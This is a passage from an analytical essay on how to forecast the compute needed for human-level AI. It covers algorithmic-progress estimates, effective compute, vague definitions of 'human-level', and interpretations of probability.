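Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than 2-fold. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from the LSTM (an earlier network design) to the Transformer, came to 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. They could account for only about 76-fold even after including other studies' estimates for the improvements they couldn't test.

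They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly the error fell with compute, C. The part of the error that a model can remove fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and as C^−0.093 for Transformers. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28), so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute goes up tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, gives an advantage of roughly 350-fold.

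They estimate that algorithms improved 3,360-fold at that budget. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The 2024 study by Ho and others had also looked for changes in the exponents and reported that they were negligible. But it relied on models that developers had already trained, and few developers train outdated designs at a modern scale. Its data therefore provide little evidence of how old designs would perform at that scale, so the experiments are the better guide on this point.

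These experiments are small, though. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 1e17 FLOP, and that the conclusions depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 1e16 FLOP. Better tuning might also improve the LSTMs, since there is little research on how to scale them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the case against a constant multiplier as conclusive. That is too strong for the language-model experiments as a whole, but they do make a constant multiplier hard to defend for the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

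Other improvements may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two separate estimates, one of 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP, and in each the gain grows with compute. An improvement can also lose its value as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that keeping all the text is best when there is enough compute.

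If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, forecasters can't treat algorithms and compute as separate trends. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives min(A, T) × T as an extreme alternative. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows. If T then rises to 1,000, this tenfold increase in compute raises capability a hundredfold.

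Forethought gives a less extreme example, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms improved 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. A forecaster who expects spending on chips to level off should therefore expect slower algorithmic progress too.

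This isn't certain, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing, and might have found other kinds of improvement if it had not been. Forethought adds that very large training runs could make algorithms useful that nobody has had reason to try. If so, past rates of improvement could overstate or understate future ones.

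### What a "2020 FLOP" can still mean

The change from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's matters most for Cotra's distribution, because Kaplan's was the published rule in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that this change saves. By their formula, a run of 1e22 FLOP under Chinchilla's rule matches one of about 6e22 under Kaplan's, while a run of 1e29 FLOP matches one of about 1e36, a difference of seven OOM. Kaplan's rule does so badly at this scale because it adds too little text as compute grows.

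Nobody would do such a lopsided run, and the formula may not hold so far beyond the data. But the example shows that the definition of "2020 algorithms" can make a much bigger difference than the earlier estimate of less than one OOM, which assumed ordinary progress at a constant rate. At very large scales, a single correction from a few years of research could have the same effect as using millions of times more compute.

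To define effective compute properly, a forecaster has to name a reference algorithm and a task. For example, a system's effective compute could be the FLOP a 2020 Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule, would need to match the system's error on a particular collection of web pages. Every system that the Transformer could match with enough compute then has a definite value, and systems with lower error have higher values. But a software factor measured at one scale applies only at that scale, so the forecaster can't multiply it by whatever compute a company will have in 2030.

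The choice of reference algorithm can even determine whether there is any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because they assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale.

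Using a more recent base year greatly reduces the error. If the analyst restates the 2030 run in 2028 FLOP, two years of progress at the three rates in the table gives factors of 1.7, 9 and 36, so the highest value is only 21 times the lowest. Forecasters could keep the error small by restating the whole distribution for current algorithms every year or two, but they would have to re-estimate the requirement each time. Naming a reference scale also helps when both runs are close to it, because even a scale-dependent gain changes little over one or two OOM.

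Naming the task is harder, because the best choice would be a task that no system can yet do. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a pioneering image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such results depend on the target score. Old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new algorithms seem to add little, but an old model may need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the factor can become astronomical for newly reached capabilities and may then mean very little. Human-level AI would be a newly reached capability, so the conversion is least reliable for the system that the distribution is about.

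When progress comes from better training data, gains on one task are also a poor guide to gains on another. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. So a FLOP of Qwen3's training could be worth many of Llama 2's on a mathematics test and less than one on forum trivia. As Millidge says, hardly anyone cares about the trivia, but it's less obvious that the benchmarks cover everything a human-level system must do.

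In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested improvements in models and data separately. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit, to larger and much more carefully filtered collections. Better data contributed most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

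Cotra assumed a slower rate of algorithmic progress to account for the difference between tasks. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she argued that researchers can work directly on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, but can't do the same for a transformative model until one exists. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* includes a "domain transfer multiplier" that adjusts the rate measured on image classifiers for the same purpose. Such adjustments are reasonable, but for now they rest on judgement, because nobody has a series of transformative models from which to measure the rate.

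### Which compute counts?

An analyst who leaves algorithms aside and just adds up FLOP still has to decide which FLOP to count. When Cotra wrote her report, most of the compute for a language model went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, such as in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

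Pre-training and reinforcement learning both belong in the total, but a FLOP in one is not interchangeable with a FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, so it may barely work on a model with too little pre-training, as Forethought notes. Once a model is good enough, the same amount of reinforcement learning could help much more than further pre-training. Epoch AI adds that developers publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training for anyone to measure progress in it reliably.

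Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model, raises the question of whether to count the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count just the 3%. Including BERT's training would make the total 34 times as large, a difference of 1.5 OOM. Later developers can use a teacher that already exists, but the first developer to reach a capability has to train any teacher it needs. It therefore makes sense to include the teacher's training when estimating the compute of the first success, at least if the developer trained the teacher for this purpose.

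Experiments also use a lot of compute. Davidson's model treats this compute as an input to research, which improves the software factor, and compares only the largest training run with the requirement. This avoids counting the same compute twice. But some experiments have to be large. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said many ideas "look good at small scale" and then fail at a larger one. A company that had only enough compute for the final run might never find out which ideas to use in it.

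Which compute to count depends on the question. The final run is enough for estimating how much compute a known recipe needs, but working out whether a company can afford to develop human-level AI also requires counting the experiments and failed runs. If a company uses nine times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, including them raises the total by one OOM. That matters a lot for the company's budget, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty from converting a 2030 run into 2020 FLOP.

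### Thinking longer instead of training more

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI wrote that September that OpenAI could get more improvement from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from more pre-training. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09, and GPT-5, at a high-effort setting, has 2.65. With their average k of 0.168, closing this gap by compute alone would take about 28 times as much compute. So by their equation, GPT-5 had at least 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5, although it used less physical compute in training.

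Part of that gain came from using the model differently. GPT-5 can work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes inference compute every time. On many benchmarks, each step up in the score takes several times as much reasoning as the one before. Epoch AI lists a rough estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. A commenter on the *Catch-Up* post noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on a widely used index of benchmarks when it reasons first and 41 when it doesn't.

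The amount of training compute needed also depends on the software around the model. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often depend heavily on how the test is run, including the prompt, the software and the amount of inference compute. Suppose the threshold is a score of 90%, and a model scores 60% with one set of software and 95% with another. The same training run would be large enough only with the second.

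A training compute requirement is incomplete without a limit on inference compute and a description of the software around the model. Allowing more inference compute can never raise the training requirement, and neither can allowing more data or effort. Adding training and inference compute together only partly solves the problem of comparing systems, because the total depends on how much work each system does. Suppose one model takes 1e27 FLOP to train and 1e15 FLOP per task, while another does the same tasks equally well but takes 1e26 FLOP to train and 1e17 FLOP per task. The second model uses less compute in total until each has done about nine billion tasks, and more after that.

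Cotra's threshold already sets a rough limit on the compute used to run the system, since her virtual human must be about as cheap as a person. At the ceiling of $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, and Cotra's optimistic 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the system could use about 7e14 FLOP per second, slightly less than her estimate for the human brain. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, $25 an hour buys 16 times as much after a decade, or about 1.1e16 FLOP per second.

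A model that is too expensive in 2020 could thus meet the threshold in 2030 without any change in its training or algorithms. A forecaster can avoid this by setting the limit in FLOP per task instead of dollars. They would then need a separate forecast of hardware prices to estimate when such a system becomes cheap enough to transform the economy.

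## What if "human-level" has no sharp threshold?

Thresholds differ in more than price. Cotra's transformative model has to make the economy grow ten times as fast. She told Filan that such a model might be superhuman at some tasks, have gaps at others, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall. For this test, she imagines copies of the model at work in today's economy. A later economy that already relied on weaker AI might gain less from the same model.

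Davidson sets a higher bar, defining AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's work is partly cognitive. "Readily" means that adapting the AI to the task would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. He treats automation as a further step, because replacing everyone who does a task also takes enough compute to run all the copies of the AI.

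Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include physical work, so their threshold requires cheap robots as well as software. They also read the contest rules to require that the systems be in use at scale by 2043. Self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job would not be enough. This high threshold explains much of their low forecast. Three of their ten estimates concern running costs (16%), robots (60%), and building enough chips and power plants (46%). The other seven multiply to 9%, compared with 0.4% for all ten. By their figures, an expensive AGI without a body would be more than twenty times as likely, although they made the seven estimates with the full threshold in mind.

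The forecasting website Metaculus defines two levels of general AI by lists of tests. Its "weakly general" system has to pass for a person in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its "first general AI system" has to pass for a person for two hours while judges send it images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one, about four years apart.

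*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a more demanding threshold called "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. A system could meet Davidson's definition but not this one, because it might be unable to run a mine or a chip factory.

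### One distribution, several targets

These thresholds should have different compute requirements. But forecasters have often started from Cotra's numbers, whatever their own threshold was.

In Cotra's calculation, the threshold mainly affects the size of the model. She allows for ten times the human brain's computation, and that figure already includes a discount because a transformative model doesn't have to do everything a person can. She told Filan that, for this reason, such a model might need only a tenth of a brain's computation.

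If a forecaster wants a fully human-level system and removes that discount, the model becomes ten times larger again. In Cotra's formula, this multiplies both F (the computation per subjective second) and P (the number of parameters) by ten. Since P has an exponent of 0.8, the training compute for the three brain-sized networks rises by a factor of 10^1.8, about 63. For the genome anchor it rises only tenfold, because the genome fixes the number of parameters. The evolution anchor doesn't change at all, since it adds up the computation in animal brains. Changing the definition should therefore change the shape of the distribution as well as its position.

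Davidson made a simpler adjustment by assuming that AGI needs ten times as much compute as transformative AI. He explains this in a footnote, although in his summary he describes the model as using "the same distribution" as Cotra's. He also reduced the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The harder target can't justify this reduction, because reaching a harder target never takes less compute. He must have been more optimistic than Cotra about what that much compute could achieve.

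Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation would affect growth and investment. One of its inputs is the compute needed to train AI that can automate all tasks, which is set to 1e36.5 FLOP by default. The documentation describes this value as a rough central estimate from Cotra's work on transformative AI. It mentions no adjustment for the fact that automating all tasks is a harder target than transformative AI.

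*GATE* and Cotra also use different units. *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, whereas Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the five-year gap amounts to a factor of 243, or 2.4 OOM. The default value in *GATE* is a number that Cotra estimated for a different target and in a different unit, although the range *GATE* allows for this input, from 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP, is wide enough to cover both differences.

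This reuse can reasonably be defended. Epoch AI suspects, in its guide to Cotra's report, that she would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. The size of the brain and the length of evolution don't depend on a forecaster's definitions, and a difference of one or two orders of magnitude is small in a distribution that spans 22. Karnofsky even describes the target as a model that can perform "the hardest tasks humans do", which sounds much more demanding than Cotra's own description.

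Still, the definition can affect the dates. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2050 to 60%, with 35% by 2036. Her main reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, rapid progress in the field, and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough.

### How much compute separates the thresholds?

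The most useful measure of how vague "human-level" is comes from Davidson, who estimates the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He starts at 20% because AI might reach 5% through a single success, such as self-driving cars, and might already be transforming the economy by 50%.

His evidence for the size of the gap is mixed and, as he admits, weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. He guesses that two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might take AI from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% bigger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. By what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times bigger would be associated with about 120 extra points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. Training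 a model ten times larger might take 10 to 100 times as much compute. But AI has different strengths from people, and a system that is weak overall may still do many tasks.

The gap could also be larger than five orders of magnitude (OOM) if the easier tasks need training only on problems that take seconds, while the hardest need training on problems that take months. Davidson's estimate of four OOM, with a range of one to eight, is a compromise between these figures.

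Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the gap is four OOM, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points. Lowering the threshold from 100% of tasks to 60% then lowers the compute needed by two OOM, which moves Davidson's central figure from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP. *GATE* also assumes a linear rise, but its default gap is about six OOM, and it assumes that computers already do 10% of tasks. The same change in threshold there lowers the compute needed by about 2.6 OOM.

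On a straight line, "nearly all" and "all" are almost equivalent, because the last 5% of tasks adds only a quarter of an OOM in Davidson's case. The last few tasks matter much more on an S-shaped curve that levels off as it approaches 100%. If 20% of tasks requires 1e32 FLOP and 99% requires 1e36 on a logistic curve, a common S-shape, then going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 1.5 OOM, and no finite amount of compute reaches 100%. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 60% reduces the requirement by 2.8 OOM.

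METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published a forecast of when AI R&D will be almost fully automated. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identifies two key uncertainties behind such forecasts: how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks, and how to measure algorithmic progress.

### Choosing an exact test

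"Human-level" is a vague term, so it is subject to the paradox of the heap. Suppose an AI system can do every cognitive task. If it lost the ability to do one obscure task, hardly anyone would stop calling it human-level. But if the same reasoning applied to every further loss, a system that could only do arithmetic would still count as human-level.

The simplest response is to stipulate a boundary. Suppose the illustrative distribution from earlier, with its median of 1e32 FLOP, is for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. A run of 1e29 FLOP then has a 16% chance of being enough. If the boundary is instead 60% of tasks, the median falls by two OOM to 1e30 FLOP. The same run is then a third of a standard deviation below the median, so its chance of being enough rises to 37%.

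Both figures answer clear questions, but someone still has to choose which question to ask. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to do this for a forecast by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" without fully specifying what it would be able to do. Redwood inferred from the company's descriptions that it would fully, or almost fully, automate AI research and development. Another reader might choose a different threshold and judge the same prediction differently.

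A stipulated test can also fail to measure what people care about. An economist who wants to know when wages will fall may find the 60% bar more useful, while a government planning for a world without human workers needs the 100% bar.

### Averaging over the possible meanings

A forecaster who can't choose between the two bars might weight them equally. The chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough is then about 26%, the average of 16% and 37%.

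Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), is the philosophical theory that best supports treating the threshold for "human-level" as an unknown fact. It holds that even vague words have exact boundaries, which depend on how people use the words, but that nobody can know where those boundaries are. If so, a system would become human-level at some exact share of tasks, and a forecaster could average over the possible values of that share as with any other unknown.

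Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, reached a similar calculation by a different route in *Probability Measures of Fuzzy Events* (1968). He let an outcome belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1, and defined the probability of the category as the expected degree:

P(human-level) = sum of (probability of each outcome × degree to which it is human-level)

Suppose a system that does all tasks is human-level to degree 1, one that does at least 60% of them but not all is human-level to degree 0.5, and anything weaker is human-level to degree 0. With 1e29 FLOP, the chance of a system that does all tasks is 16%, and the chance of one that does at least 60% is 37%, so the chance of one in the middle group is 21%. Zadeh's formula gives 16% plus half of 21%, which is again 26%.

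If the degree rises with the share of tasks, Zadeh's formula always gives the same result as averaging over exact boundaries with suitable weights, but the number means something different. The formula gives 50% both for a run that is certain to produce a system that is human-level to degree 0.5 and for a run with an even chance of producing either a system that can do everything or one that is useless. Anyone preparing for the result would want to know which kind of run it was.

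The 26% combines uncertainty about what 1e29 FLOP can produce with uncertainty about what "human-level" means. Suppose a company does the run and gets a system that can do 70% of cognitive tasks. That resolves the first uncertainty, but a forecaster who averages the two readings of "human-level" must still give a 50% chance that the compute was enough, because the system meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. More tests won't change this figure. An epistemicist can insist that the term still has a sharp boundary that we don't know, but has no way to discover where it is.

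Averaging can also hide disagreements. Another forecaster might accept only the 100% bar but expect a lower requirement, with a median of about 8e30 FLOP. She would also put the chance at 26%, even though the two forecasters expect different things from the same run.

Averaging the 16% and the 37% makes sense when someone will decide whether a system counts as "human-level". For example, OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. How such a panel would rule is a matter of fact, so a forecaster can reasonably assign a probability to it. Without a panel or some other agreed way of deciding, it is better to report the two figures separately.

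### Giving a range

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), deny that there is a hidden boundary. They say that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Stalnaker's answer to the puzzle about Bizet and Verdi has the same structure.

If 60% and 100% are the lowest and highest acceptable bars, the run has a 16% chance of definitely being enough and a 63% chance of definitely not being enough. There is a 21% chance that whether the run is enough has no answer. A forecaster can report this as a range from 16% to 37%. The width of the range represents the vagueness of "human-level", and each endpoint still includes the uncertainty about compute.

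But the range of acceptable readings has no sharp limits either. If AI able to do 20% of tasks also counts, the upper figure becomes 63%. The chance also depends on the size of the gap. With the 60% bar, it is 20% if the gap is one OOM instead of four, and 63% if the gap is eight OOM. Better measurements of how capability grows with compute could reduce the uncertainty about the gap, but no measurement can settle which bar "human-level" refers to.

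### Replacing the threshold with a curve

A forecaster can also avoid the word altogether and state the requirement for each level of capability. With a gap of four OOM spread evenly, the illustrative distribution gives these figures:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Median requirement (FLOP) | Chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1e28 | 63% |
| 40% | 1e29 | 50% |
| 60% | 1e30 | 37% |
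| 80% | 1e31 | 25% |
| 100% | 1e32 | 16% |

People who define "human-level" differently can each use the row that fits their definition. They can also use the table to estimate what a given training run would achieve. For example, a run of 1e29 FLOP has an even chance of producing a system that can do at least 40% of cognitive tasks.

A curve is also better for predicting dates, because systems that fall short of the top row can help researchers reach it. Davidson finds that if the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap brings AGI sooner, since AI that can do 20% of the work arrives earlier and speeds up research. Crossing his four-OOM gap takes about eight years in a simple calculation that leaves out this speedup. In his simulations, which include it and also vary the other inputs, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is about three years. The vagueness of "human-level"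 may therefore affect the date less than its size in FLOP suggests.

The curve is only as reliable as its measure of capability. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, based on the size of the AI market. *GATE* starts in 2025 with 10% of all tasks, partly because this fits the share of world output that goes to computing. The two models count different kinds of tasks and automation, but the gap between their starting points still shows how hard the share is to measure. Davidson also acknowledges that tasks change. People invent new kinds of work, so AI could do every task that existed in 2020 and still leave jobs for humans.

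A single scale also assumes that AI systems learn tasks in roughly the same order. Davidson illustrates this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape that slowly floods as AI improves, with arithmetic and chess on low ground and science and art higher up. But two systems that can each do 60% of tasks may not do the same 60%, and one might be far more useful for research or for running a company.

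Even so, the curve is the best of these options for forecasting compute. It makes the assumptions about capability explicit, and anyone who needs a single figure can still choose a row. A range is a reasonable fallback when the forecast has to use the term "human-level".

### Uneven systems and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

All four approaches would be easier to apply if AI systems improved evenly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release on 3 September 2026, shows why they are hard to apply in practice. That month, the Spanish newspaper Expansión published an article titled *AGI has arrived*, which reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, although the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on its puzzles, depending on the software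 around the model.

Astra is much better at mathematics than most professionals. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's agents have done less well on long research projects. More than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

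People can disagree about whether Astra is AGI, depending on whether they judge it by its best results or require it to do almost every job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition clearly excludes it, since robots don't yet do nearly all physical work. Cotra's test is harder to apply because it concerns what many copies of the model could do. Economic growth has not increased tenfold, but a few weeks of limited release is too short to show whether the model meets her test.

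Reliability makes the boundary even less clear. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In METR's original estimates from November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Claude was well ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%, so which model was more capable depended on the success rate required.

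Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, so closing the gap would take about 14 months at that pace. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they would add about 1.2 OOM of effective compute in that time, even without any added chips. On Davidson's evenly spread scale, this is equivalent to moving the bar by 24 percentage points. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that a forecaster who says AI must be able to "do" a task, without giving a success rate, can leave more than an OOM undecided.

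A dispute like the one over Astra also affects what forecasters learn from a training run. Suppose a run worth 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms produces a system whose status people dispute. A forecaster who accepts it as human-level concludes that the requirement is at most 1e29 FLOP, while one who rejects it, and thinks the developers used the compute well, concludes that the requirement is higher. On the illustrative curve, ruling out everything up to 1e29 FLOP moves the second forecaster's median from 1e32 to about 4e32 FLOP. The two then disagree by at least 3.6 OOM about the compute needed for "human-level AI", although they may agree about everything the system can do.

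## What do the probabilities express?

Suppose forecasters have agreed on a threshold, a set of methods and everything else that the requirement R depends on. R is then at least roughly a single number, but nobody knows it. The illustrative curve still gives a 16% chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough. Since R is either at most 1e29 FLOP or more than that, it's not obvious what the 16% describes.

The same puzzle arises for any unknown constant. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace put the mass of Saturn at one part in 3,512 of the sun's, and gave odds of 11,000 to 1 that this was within 1% of the true value. Saturn's mass was fixed, so the odds described how well Laplace knew it.

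### Frequency, chance, support and belief

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. R has only one value, so there is no series. A forecaster could use the record of AI research instead, but applying frequencies strictly gives absurd results. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an earlier report on when AGI might arrive, mentions Hans Reichenbach's proposal of estimating a probability by dividing the number of successes by the number of observations. Someone who had seen three sunrises would then be certain of a fourth, and after 64 years of AI research without AGI, the probability of AGI next year would be zero.

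A physical chance, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying this year, is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The value of R is already settled, so R either has no physical chance of being below 1e29 or has a chance of exactly 0 or 1. If R is defined as the least compute at which a training run would have had an even chance of success, the 16% is about how much compute a run needs to have that even chance, not about whether the run succeeds.

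The compute used for the first human-level AI, by contrast, depends on events that haven't happened, such as what companies decide to build, so there may be a physical chance that it is below 1e29 FLOP. But nobody knows that chance, so a forecaster who says 30% is still reporting a belief.

Evidential support does apply to constants. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap thought of probability as a relation between evidence and a claim, so that everyone with the same evidence should arrive at the same number. Davidson's approach is close to this. He asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. He describes his results as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". In one special case, his formula is equivalent to one of Carnap's.

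Nobody has found a rule that derives a unique probability from the evidence. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thinks is too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. His central estimate is 8%, but inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%, and he expects others using his method to get different results.

A credence is one person's degree of belief in a claim, which can be about anything, including a constant. Two people can have different credences without either making a mistake in logic. Cotra calls her curves subjective probability distributions, so they are credences. She gives 80% to the claim that the long-horizon network, or something that needs less compute, would work. She could see how someone might say about a third, but not how they could go much lower. So in her view, the evidence limits which credences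 are reasonable but doesn't narrow them to one.

### One unknown number is not many random ones

Whether the 16% is about an unknown constant or about chance matters in practice. Suppose ten companies each do a run of 1e29 FLOP with the same methods. If every run had an independent 16% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be more than 80%. But if the requirement is a fixed, unknown number and 16% is the probability that 1e29 FLOP meets it, the runs nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, and the probability that at least one succeeds stays close to 16%. The nine extra runs then add very little, except that another run may succeed if one fails through bad luck in training.

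The two kinds of uncertainty also respond differently to evidence. In Davidson's example, Alex gives 50% to the hypothesis that each press of a red button has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% to the hypothesis that the button never makes one. He therefore gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. If he keeps using 25% for every press, he gets a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. But he also gives a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and the two figures add up to more than 100%.

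His mistake is not updating the weights. A silent press is more likely if the button is dead, so after one silent press he should raise the probability that it is dead from 50% to 67%. The correct chance of a sound within three presses is 44%. A forecaster must update the weights on the anchors in the same way. If a well-tuned run of 1e28 FLOP with 2020 methods failed, it would rule out half of the lifetime anchor's curve and almost none of the long-horizon curve. The lifetime anchor's weight should fall from 5% to slightly more than 2.5%.

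### Probabilities as prices

If the 16% is a degree of belief, there should be some way to tell that a person has it. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed defining a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. Someone whose degree of belief is 16% will buy or sell, for $16, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

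This also explains why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster will pay $16 for a ticket that pays $100 if 1e29 FLOP is enough, and $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not. Someone can sell her both for $106, and she loses $6 whatever the truth is, because exactly one ticket pays out. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from preferences instead of prices. A forecaster might choose between winning $100 if 1e29 FLOP is enough for human-level AI and winning $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. If she has no preference when 16 balls are red, her credence is 16%. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if she assigned each claim a single probability and maximised expected utility.

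*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay on how precise beliefs should be, defines credences as the weights people give to possibilities when they make decisions, rather than identifying them with betting behaviour. On this definition, the odds people accept result from their credences, and one can ask whether those credences are reasonable.

### Bets that nobody can settle

Almost certainly, nobody will ever do a training run to test whether 1e34 FLOP would have been enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2020. A ticket that pays $100 once somebody has shown that it would have been enough is therefore worth almost nothing, and so is a ticket on the opposite claim. If prices are probabilities, both claims have a probability close to zero, although the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

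De Finetti would probably have accepted the consequence, because he held that probabilities should concern things people can in principle observe. Forecasters who want to keep the 16% can respond in several ways.

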